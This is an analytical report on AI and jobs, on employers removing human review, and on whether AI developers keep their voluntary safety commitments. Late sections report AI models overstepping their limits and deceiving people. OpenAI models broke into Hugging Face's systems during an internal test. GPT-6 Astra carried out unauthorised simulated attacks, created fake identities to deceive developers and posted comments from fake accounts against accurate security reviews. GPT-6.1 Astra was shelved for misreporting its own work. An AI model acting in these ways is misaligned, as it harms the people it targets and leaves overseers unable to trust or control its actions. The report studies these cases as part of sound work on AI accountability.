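An industry whose profits fell as its firms automated and laid off many workers would be evidence for the layoff trap, since cheaper production should normally raise profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say displacement has not yet been large or fast enough to produce this pattern.

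### What has happened to jobs so far

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month and ranked their occupations by exposure to AI. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the rest.

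Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The losses were largest in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks, as one would expect if AI were responsible.

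The study does not prove that AI caused the decline. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. Young workers' employment growth differed by about 18 percentage points between the occupations most and least exposed to AI, comparing the top and bottom fifths. Adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who had been to college reduced the difference to about 9 points, which was only marginally significant. Employers may have become less keen to hire graduates for reasons other than AI, though AI could also be why a degree now helps less. The decline is also steeper in the ADP sample than in national surveys.

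Danish data allow a more direct comparison, because they show which employers had adopted AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked survey answers from 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, workers who used chatbots had fared no differently on either measure than similar workers who didn't. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%.

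Young workers' employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the early decline. It isn't conclusive, because a firm may stop hiring juniors in expectation of AI it has not yet adopted, or because it is losing business to a rival that has adopted AI. The Danish records also end in December 2024, ten months before the best agent scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index.

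*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant increase in unemployment among Americans aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree in the summer of 2026. It compared their unemployment with the same months in the four previous years, and compared the change over time with the changes for older graduates and young people without degrees. The result held even when people who wanted a job but were not looking for one were counted. This does not contradict the payroll data, since a graduate who hoped to be a programmer but works in a shop is employed.

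Several economists at regional Federal Reserve banks have also found that the main change is in hiring. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, reports that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022 because people take longer to find work, not because they lose jobs faster. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, found that the chance of finding a job had fallen more in highly exposed occupations.

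The Dallas Fed disagrees about which hiring has slowed. It attributes the fall in young people's employment mainly to fewer people taking a job without first being unemployed, and sees only a slight effect on the overall unemployment rate. A later article from the bank, Smith's *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* (2026), concludes that generative AI has reduced demand for positions whose tasks it can do more efficiently than people.

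By contrast, an October analysis by Yale's Budget Lab found no clear effect on employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Dismissals may also be more common in some places than the payroll data suggest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among exposed college-educated workers in California. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, by Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), now uses unemployment insurance claims to follow AI-related job losses in the state.

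The national totals are hard to interpret. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report that puts American white-collar employment 1.5 million below its pre-pandemic trend, though the report's researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Some of those companies may have blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway. American employers added 165,000 jobs in October 2026, according to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report* (2026).

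AI has probably kept some young people from getting a first job in their chosen occupation, but it has not caused mass unemployment. Most of the detailed studies stop by the summer of 2026, so they can't measure how the models released that autumn will affect employment.

### Who pays for forecasts and retraining

AI developers' forecasts vary widely. In 2025, Anthropic's Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%. OpenAI's Altman has since said that he expected more displacement by now than has occurred. AI companies may gain from either alarming or reassuring forecasts, since predicting mass job losses also advertises how capable their products are.

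Developers can help forecast job displacement at little cost, because they can see what people use their models for. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data that Anthropic publishes on this to distinguish AI that replaces workers from AI that assists them. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers, but some signs of slower hiring of young people. Research like this can earn a developer goodwill with governments and customers, which may be why developers do it without any law requiring them to.

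Retraining is much more expensive. At $10,000 a person, a course for 100,000 displaced workers would cost $1 billion, and the workers and their next employers would get most of the benefit. Leading developers promised the White House in 2023 that they would support worker training, but each would profit if the others paid for it. A government can avoid this problem by taxing all of them. It can also recover some of the cost when retrained workers start paying tax again.

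### When employers remove human checks

Safety spending is more directly connected to jobs when an employer dismisses a worker who was there to catch mistakes. Suppose an insurer's AI system gets one claim in 20 wrong. A reviewer costs $1 a claim and catches 99% of the errors. Each error that gets through costs the insurer $500 and the claimant $5,000. The reviewer prevents almost $25 in losses to the insurer per claim, so the insurer keeps the reviewer.

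The developer then improves the system until it gets only one claim in 600 wrong. Checking now saves the insurer about 83 cents a claim, which is less than the review costs, so the insurer dismisses the reviewer. Wrong decisions more than triple, from one in every 2,000 claims to one in 600, even though the system is more reliable. Counting the claimants' losses, the review would still have saved about $9 a claim.

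Keeping a reviewer alert is another problem. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a 2025 paper by Bastani and Cachon, which found that as AI becomes more reliable, giving people enough incentive to check it properly becomes prohibitively expensive.

Companies that have replaced people with AI are easy to find, but it is harder to show that they did so too early. Salesforce, a business software company, replaced 4,000 customer-support workers with AI. In February 2026, the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary. Showing that either company acted too soon would require records of its errors before and after the cuts.

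Courts have punished lawyers for citing cases that AI had invented. This is a clear example of a missing check, but the lawyers had failed to check the cases themselves rather than dismissed a colleague who did the checking. Some employers have instead added checks. Danish workers in Humlum and Vestergaard's survey reported new tasks that included reviewing AI's output for quality and compliance.

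A developer can reduce the danger by measuring how often its system fails at a particular job and telling customers plainly. Competition gives it a reason to be less frank, since a customer who hears about the failures may buy from a rival that keeps quiet. But even an honest developer can't make the insurer care about claimants' losses. The insurer would have to be liable for them, or a regulator would have to require the review.

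### Workers' bargaining strength

Workers have power partly because their employers need them. Suppose a strike costs a company $1 million a day. If AI can cover 80% of the strikers' work, the strike costs $200,000 a day, and the company can hold out five times as long for the same loss. Workers' power also depends on what other jobs they can get. Irwin and Brown quote Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three American presidents, who argues that workers with several job offers can demand better pay and conditions.

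The same reasoning applies to governments, as in Davidson and colleagues' argument about coups. A government that can run its economy with AI and tax a few companies instead of millions of workers has less reason to fear a general strike or to keep its people content.

Scherer argues that there is no evidence generative AI is replacing large numbers of knowledge workers or can do so. Pay data give this view some support. In Denmark, chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings, and in the American payroll data, employers adjusted by hiring fewer people rather than by changing base pay. But pay records omit young people who never get hired, and weaker bargaining power may take years to affect wages.

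People can also have political influence without being economically necessary. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in democracies are careful not to offend them because they vote. The danger is therefore greater where elections are not free or a government has begun to weaken them.

Sperling wants governments to aim for full employment rather than rely on cash payments to people who have lost their jobs. He proposes using the proceeds of AI to create work in caregiving, education and public services. Full employment would still let workers leave a bad employer, but it might not restore their power to stop the economy by striking.

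### Do weak safety incentives amplify job losses?

The case for amplification is strongest where employers remove human checks. A developer may have left out better tests of how its system performs in a particular job and plain warnings about its errors, and competition could plausibly explain why. But none of the examples above shows both that a developer omitted such safety measures to keep up with a rival and that an employer then dismissed its reviewers too soon.

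Weak safeguards hardly affect job losses in general, so weak safety incentives can add to the harm only by leaving less time to prepare. A race between developers probably does shorten that time, though nobody has measured by how much. A single developer that held back would save few jobs, because employers could buy a rival's model. If all developers slowed down, workers would gain time, but it would help them only if someone used it to create jobs or retrain people.

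A biosecurity filter refuses a small number of requests that few people have a good reason to make. A developer cannot refuse clerical work in the same way, because its customers pay for that work and many other people benefit when it gets cheaper. Compensation can also replace much of a lost wage, but it cannot undo a pandemic. A government that wants to protect workers can tax automation or subsidise employment directly, without going through developers.

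## Whether developers keep their voluntary commitments

Leading AI companies made a set of promises to the White House in 2023, a small part of which was support for worker training. A partly overlapping group made a second set at a summit in Seoul the following year. Researchers have since compared both sets with what the companies have published, and the largest American developers did much better than most other signatories. But a company that publishes more does not necessarily do more, and some promises are so loosely worded that almost any effort would satisfy them.

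### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Under the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies promised to:

1. test their AI systems before release, partly with independent experts
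2. share information about risks with other companies, governments and researchers
3. protect unreleased model weights from hackers and from their own staff
4. help outsiders find and report flaws
5. give users a way to tell when AI has made something, such as a watermark
6. report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do, and on suitable uses
7. give priority to research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
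8. develop AI that helps with society's greatest problems (worker training comes under this promise).

The July version applied only to models more powerful than those then on the market, such as GPT-4. Read literally, it placed no obligations on a company whose models never surpassed GPT-4. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best one.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the White House set up no way to monitor the companies' promises or report progress to the public.

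### Scoring sixteen companies

Wang and colleagues divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The companies satisfied 53% of the indicators on average. OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 (83%), Anthropic 24, Google 23 and Microsoft 22. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, satisfied four (13%).

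| Promise | Average score | Companies that satisfied one part of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watermarking | 92% | Joining work on industry standards: 15 of 16 |
| Public reporting | 64% | Reporting what models can do: 16 |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Giving safety teams real power: 2 |
| Sharing information | 53% | Sharing it with governments: 2 |
| Testing before release | 35% | Covering all the risks named in the promise: 2 |
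| Society's greatest problems | 35% | Helping citizens understand AI: 0 |
| Outside reporting of flaws | 34% | Offering rewards for flaws or covering AI in an existing scheme: 8 |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | Publishing evidence of any protection: 5 or 6 |

The watermarking score overstates how well the companies did, because those that made no audio or image models passed automatically. Without the four watermarking indicators, the overall average falls to about 47%.

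The paper gives two averages for the security of model weights because it scores Palantir at zero in one place and 100% in another. Counting Palantir as zero, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Some of them hardly build models, so they had few weights to protect, and others may have kept their security measures private to avoid helping thieves. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed two of the three measures that Wang and colleagues looked for, so a company can evidently disclose something about its security without revealing much that would help a thief.

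Only the sixth promise required companies to publish anything about their own conduct. For most of the others, a score of zero means the researchers found no public evidence that the company kept the promise, though it may have done so privately.

The scores also depend on judgement. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 items and agreed on 363. That is well above the roughly 240 expected from random guessing, given that about half the final scores were yes and half no. They settled the remaining quarter by discussion. Small gaps between companies, such as OpenAI's lead of one indicator over Anthropic, therefore mean little.

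A journalist at *MIT Technology Review* tried a different method in 2024 and asked the first seven signatories what they had done. Six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the journalist found progress on testing, watermarking and safety research, but less on sharing information and on the reporting of flaws by outsiders. The two methods produced broadly similar results, though both rely on companies' own accounts.

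### Newer evidence on the same promises

The scores describe companies at the end of 2024, and later evidence covers only some of the promises. In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, agreed to share information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026, the forum reported that they had done so, without naming the companies involved or the kinds of incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). This is probably progress on the second promise, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

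OpenAI told the institute that it has no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. The White House promise was only to work towards sharing information, so OpenAI can keep it without such a requirement.

Developers still do most of their own testing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. Developers also fund some of the outside evaluators that test their models. In the White House promise, developers agreed to use independent experts "in part", which they can satisfy with very little outside testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes public reporting on outside audits as inconsistent.

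### The Seoul commitments

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* says Politico reported in April 2024, before the Seoul summit, that three of them had not yet done so.

In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Nine had also signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The others were Mistral from France, xAI from the United States, Zhipu (now Z.AI) from China, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign.

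Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. The company would not develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risk below the thresholds. The companies also promised to report publicly on how they carried out these commitments, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.

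These promises are more specific than the White House ones, and anyone can see whether a company has published a framework. Checking the rest is harder, because each company sets its own thresholds and judges its own safeguards. Companies promise to explain "how, if at all" outsiders help to assess whether they follow their frameworks, so a company could answer that outsiders play no part. The forum post *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* noted at the time that the text does not settle where to set the thresholds or whether the safeguards are good enough. A company could therefore comply with the text while setting thresholds so high that no model would reach them for years.

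### Who met the deadline

Ten of the original 16 companies had published a framework by March 2025, a month after the deadline, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, though xAI's was only a draft. IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counted neither. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Z.AI had published nothing.

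Four companies joined later. Of these, Magic and Nvidia published frameworks, and 01.AI and MiniMax did not. That made 12 out of 20.

The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks AI companies' promises, judged the companies more harshly that February. It found that most of the 16, including Meta and xAI as well as Mistral, had not fully met the commitment. Meta and xAI had published documents, so they pass a test of whether a framework exists but fail a test of whether it contains everything the company promised. The second test is closer to what the companies signed, but it relies more on the assessor's judgement.

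Little changed after the deadline. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still counted 12 published frameworks in December 2025. When the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, Mistral and Z.AI were more than a year late with theirs. Z.AI helped write a 2026 risk management framework for open-weight models, but it is guidance for developers in general. Mistral clearly breached its commitment, which is worrying because its models have weak biological safeguards.

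A published framework can still be weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria and gave Anthropic's 34%. The criteria require much more than the Seoul commitments do, so a low score does not show that a developer broke its commitments.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes the most widely reported grades of AI companies' safety. For the July 2026 edition, it gathered public evidence available up to 3 June on nine developers and sent each a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then used 37 indicators to grade the companies in six areas, ranging from current harms to plans for controlling AI that is more capable than people. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an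 A.

The table adds each company's score from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published a year earlier.

| Developer | Signed at Seoul | Published a framework by June 2026 | Score, July 2025 | Score and grade, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 2.64 | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 2.10 | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 1.76 | 2.01 (C) |
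| Meta | Yes | Yes | 1.06 | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.AI | Yes | No | 0.62 | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba | No | No | Not graded | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | 1.23 | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | No | No | 0.37 | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | Yes | No | Not graded | 0.33 (F) |

The index mostly grades the quality of a company's safety practices rather than whether the company has kept its promises. DeepSeek had made no Seoul promise to break when it didn't publish a framework, but it still received a failing grade. xAI published its framework and also failed. The reviewers found that nothing in that framework connected a breach of its thresholds to a decision about releasing a model.

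One of the reviewers' findings was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if a model became too dangerous, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported on 7 July. An NPR item published the same day, Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), attributes a very similar finding to "a new third-party review". It does not name the review, but given the date and the finding, it is almost certainly the index.

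The overall grades barely reflect this retreat. Anthropic's score rose by 0.02 over the year, although in February 2026 the company dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. An average over dozens of indicators can hide the loss of one important promise. The institute also added indicators and changed its panel between editions, so such a small rise is not evidence of improvement.

The graders are not neutral. The Future of Life Institute publishes the index partly to pressure companies through their reputations, and Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks. Several of the reviewers share those concerns. The indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. A careful company could reasonably decline to do either.

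Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers of open-weight models, whose customers can add their own safety controls. The complaint is partly fair where the index tests safeguards that a developer expects its customers to supply. But it does not explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised, since Meta published one while releasing its own models' weights.

Wang and colleagues also ranked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google above Meta, using quite different criteria. This suggests that the ranking doesn't depend much on the institute's opinions. But both assessments rely heavily on what companies disclose, so both could favour companies that disclose more.

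### What developers do when outsiders find a problem

The fourth White House promise was meant to let outsiders find flaws so that companies could fix them quickly. At Seoul, companies agreed to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which the Belfer Center published in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for signs that this happens.

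Casper and colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and independent testers published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about frontier models. They narrowed these to 211 that concerned an identifiable model or developer and pointed to a possible hazard under developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met their criteria for a significant risk.

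For 154 of the 179 findings (86%), they found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. A response counted only if the company described a definite step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. The researchers found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of those involved binding action.

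The study counts a fix as a response only if the company publicly linked it to the finding, so the 86% is not the share of problems that companies ignored. Without that link, even a real fix like the one OpenAI made to GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio's test on DNA screening would count as no response.

Companies may also have replaced some of the models before anyone asked for a fix. Even so, the result would be reassuring only if unannounced fixes were very common. If companies had dealt with half of the 154 findings without announcing it, 77 would remain, or 43% of all the significant risks.

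No company had agreed to answer every outside finding in public, so the study is better evidence about accountability than about broken commitments. It still matters to anyone who relies on outside testing as a check, because an evaluator who hears nothing back does not know whether to test a fix or warn the public.

### How a company can keep a promise and change little

Vague wording makes some promises very easy to keep. Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for any reasonable step towards a commitment and did not subtract for conduct that undermined it. All 16 companies in the study earned the point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by a US government agency, though the researchers could not tell whether its members shared anything about risks. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations,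 even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

A company can keep its promise to report on safety tests without giving readers enough information to tell whether its model is dangerous. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually don't explain why their results show that a model is safe, especially for biological and cyber risks, where the models often score highly.

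A voluntary commitment can also fail to cover the stage at which danger arises. The White House commitment covers testing before public release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers had finished their work only after a period of broad use inside the company, which is compatible with the commitment. However, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test.

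The index came out the same month as the break-in, and its grades could not have shown whether OpenAI or Anthropic was more likely to have a serious accident. The reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it tested for more kinds of risk than its rivals. They did notice some of the weakness, and gave OpenAI only a D+ in the area that includes monitoring models during internal use. But Anthropic got the same D+ and later reported fewer worrying incidents.

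Companies can also rewrite a promise before they have to keep it. METR's *Published company policies* lists eight revisions to Anthropic's framework since September 2023. The Seoul text lets companies change their approaches if they publicly explain why, but its promise not to develop or deploy a model above the threshold has no exception for what competitors do. A company that would pause only if its rivals paused too has arguably abandoned that promise, even if none of its models has yet crossed the threshold.

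Public evidence can make a company look worse than it is, because assessors miss work it keeps private, or better than it is, because they mostly have to trust what it publishes. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify companies' claims. It also does not grade how much companies invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it.

Giving outside evaluators access to a company helps with both problems. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report and let it publish without their approval, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). METR still left out some supporting details without marking each omission. The paper recommends that evaluators with such access publish detailed reports at least every quarter. A developer could then say which recommendations it will adopt,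 by when, and who is responsible, and evaluators could check whether it did so.

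## Whether voluntary commitments change what developers do

High compliance with a safety pledge doesn't show that the pledge changed what companies do. If 90% of companies that pledge to use outside testers do so, but 80% of companies that don't sign also use them, the pledge accounts for a difference of at most 10 percentage points. Its effect may be smaller or even zero, because companies that already use outside testers give up the least by signing and so may be more likely to sign.

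Only about a dozen companies build frontier models, and most of them have signed the same pledges, so researchers cannot easily make this comparison for AI. They have to look at individual decisions instead. A commitment is more likely to have changed what a developer did if:

1. the developer gave up something valuable, such as sales, time or its lead
2. it acted on a promise it had already made, and said so at the time
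3. it kept to its decision while its rivals pressed on.

A decision can show all three signs even if a promise didn't cause it. A developer may accept a costly delay because it fears a lawsuit, or cite a safety promise to explain a delay caused by a bad training run. A promise can also change what a developer does without producing any of the signs. For example, engineers may build a safeguard early because they know the promise will require it for the next model.

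### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had concluded this the night before. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

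Eleven days later, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as saying that its largest planned such run "remains on hold" while it trains and tests on a smaller scale. Many other Astra and cybersecurity projects were waiting for tougher security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

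The pause came at a bad time for OpenAI's business. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, cites reports that OpenAI's sales had grown 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's sales that quarter were above $11.5 billion, and some of OpenAI's shareholders were disappointed. But Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones, so the immediate loss of sales was probably small.

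OpenAI tied the slowdown to an earlier promise more clearly than in any other recent case. Its framework had committed it to pausing development at the Critical threshold, and it had never before paused any development over safety (Fortune, 2026). The break-in at Hugging Face a few weeks earlier makes the promise's effect harder to isolate. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives both the break-in and the Astra results as reasons for tightening its safeguards. OpenAI might have slowed down without any framework after the accident, with a state investigation under way. But Astra had no part in the break-in, so the framework is the better explanation for the restrictions on that model.

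OpenAI also acted while its closest rival, Anthropic, carried on. Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the behaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The article also notes that neither company was stopping.

The slowdown on Astra was short. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first OpenAI model to do so, and described the stronger safeguards it would have on release. OpenAI launched it as GPT-6 Astra the same month. If the safeguards were ready, the framework should have produced a short pause, but outsiders had little means of judging whether they were. 刘 reports that some readers asked what evidence anyone outside the company could check. Others suspected marketing, or thought that laboratories might start using safety to explain disappointing training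 runs.

The promise was also less definite than it looked. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, observed that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. The company therefore had to decide what protection would be adequate with a valuable model already waiting. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, because it no longer suited the systems the company was building.

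The August pause is still the best evidence that a voluntary framework can change a frontier developer's decisions. Staff who wanted to slow down could point to the threshold as a written rule, and overriding it would have meant breaking a public promise while journalists, investigators and rivals were watching.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, writes that it was expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. OpenAI cancelled the release at the end of September. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within its authorised task and whether it honestly reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps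 GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

The news that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 broke the day before the company's annual developer conference. Jackson (2026) writes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic and that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. That makes it less likely that OpenAI shelved the model for publicity. But the company kept the underlying base model for later versions, so it did not lose the expensive early training. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, about two and a half to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have appeared.

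The link to a commitment is weaker than in August, because Jain referred to the company's alignment tests and not to a threshold in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold back. A business that gives an AI agent access to its files does not want one that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did, and OpenAI could lose that customer over one serious mistake, so a developer with no safety promises might have shelved the same model.

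OpenAI did not hold every model to the standard that GPT-6.1 failed. Jackson cites a report that the UK's AI Security Institute published the same day as the news, which found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to post comments arguing against accurate security reviews. It often seemed to realise it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra on sale. Withdrawing a model that customers already rely on costs much more than holding back a new one, so a developer may well accept behaviour in an existing model that would stop it from releasing a new one.

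### Anthropic's six-week delay

Dario Amodei announced Anthropic's delay in an essay on 30 November. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes it as a sequel to his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In the September essay, he proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that industry and democratic governments jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States work with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

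*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main passage of the second essay. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident prompted the decision and that the company would use the time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up.

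Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would halve a developer's three-month lead if its rivals kept their pace and nothing else changed. But Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay, so the training run that starts in January can use whatever they have learned since November.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose worked example Gan used, estimated this effect. In its model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 5–7% of its length (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. It expects a larger effect from a separate measure in the essay, a waiting period between developing a model and using it to help build better ones. Anthropic will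 experiment with a 14-day wait, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days, kept up throughout a period of rapid AI progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges, and the second row assumes that developers apply the waiting period to every small improvement. A waiting period has more effect than a delay to pretraining because it interrupts the process by which each model speeds up work on the next, while the delay postpones one step of that process.

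If the delay slows Anthropic's research by only 2 to 3 days, as the forecasters estimate, the company gives up little of its long-term position, although it may still lose some sales by releasing its next model later. So short a slowdown would also do little to hold back dangerous capabilities, but that was not the purpose of the delay. If six weeks of security work stops a foreign government from stealing the weights, the benefit could be large, and the forecasters' estimate does not include it.

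Anthropic delayed a training run on its own nine months after dropping its promise to pause unilaterally, so it is hard to credit the delay to an earlier promise. Amodei says the company recently decided to require a higher standard than it had before, and he presents its actions as first steps towards following the law he proposes. This suggests that its leaders' judgement mattered more than the text of its framework.

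Outsiders also cannot yet tell how much Anthropic gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining another model and would use the six weeks for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that somebody inside would probably expose a fake pause. Evaluators working inside Anthropic could settle the question by comparing its computing schedules from before and after the decision. Nobody will know until January at the earliest whether the delay holds while rivals continue.

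### Whether one company's example spreads

A developer's restraint could matter more if other developers copied it. Amodei (2026) calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. He says that after a few candidates have done so, the other companies nearly always become more interested in the practice, and that customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

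This mechanism is plausible because a few hundred researchers have skills that every frontier developer wants. It also requires no formal commitment. But Amodei is describing his own recruitment policy, and candidates who want to please a new employer may exaggerate how much its safety practices mattered to them. Mowshowitz (2026) raises this worry in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, though he thinks the effects are usually good.

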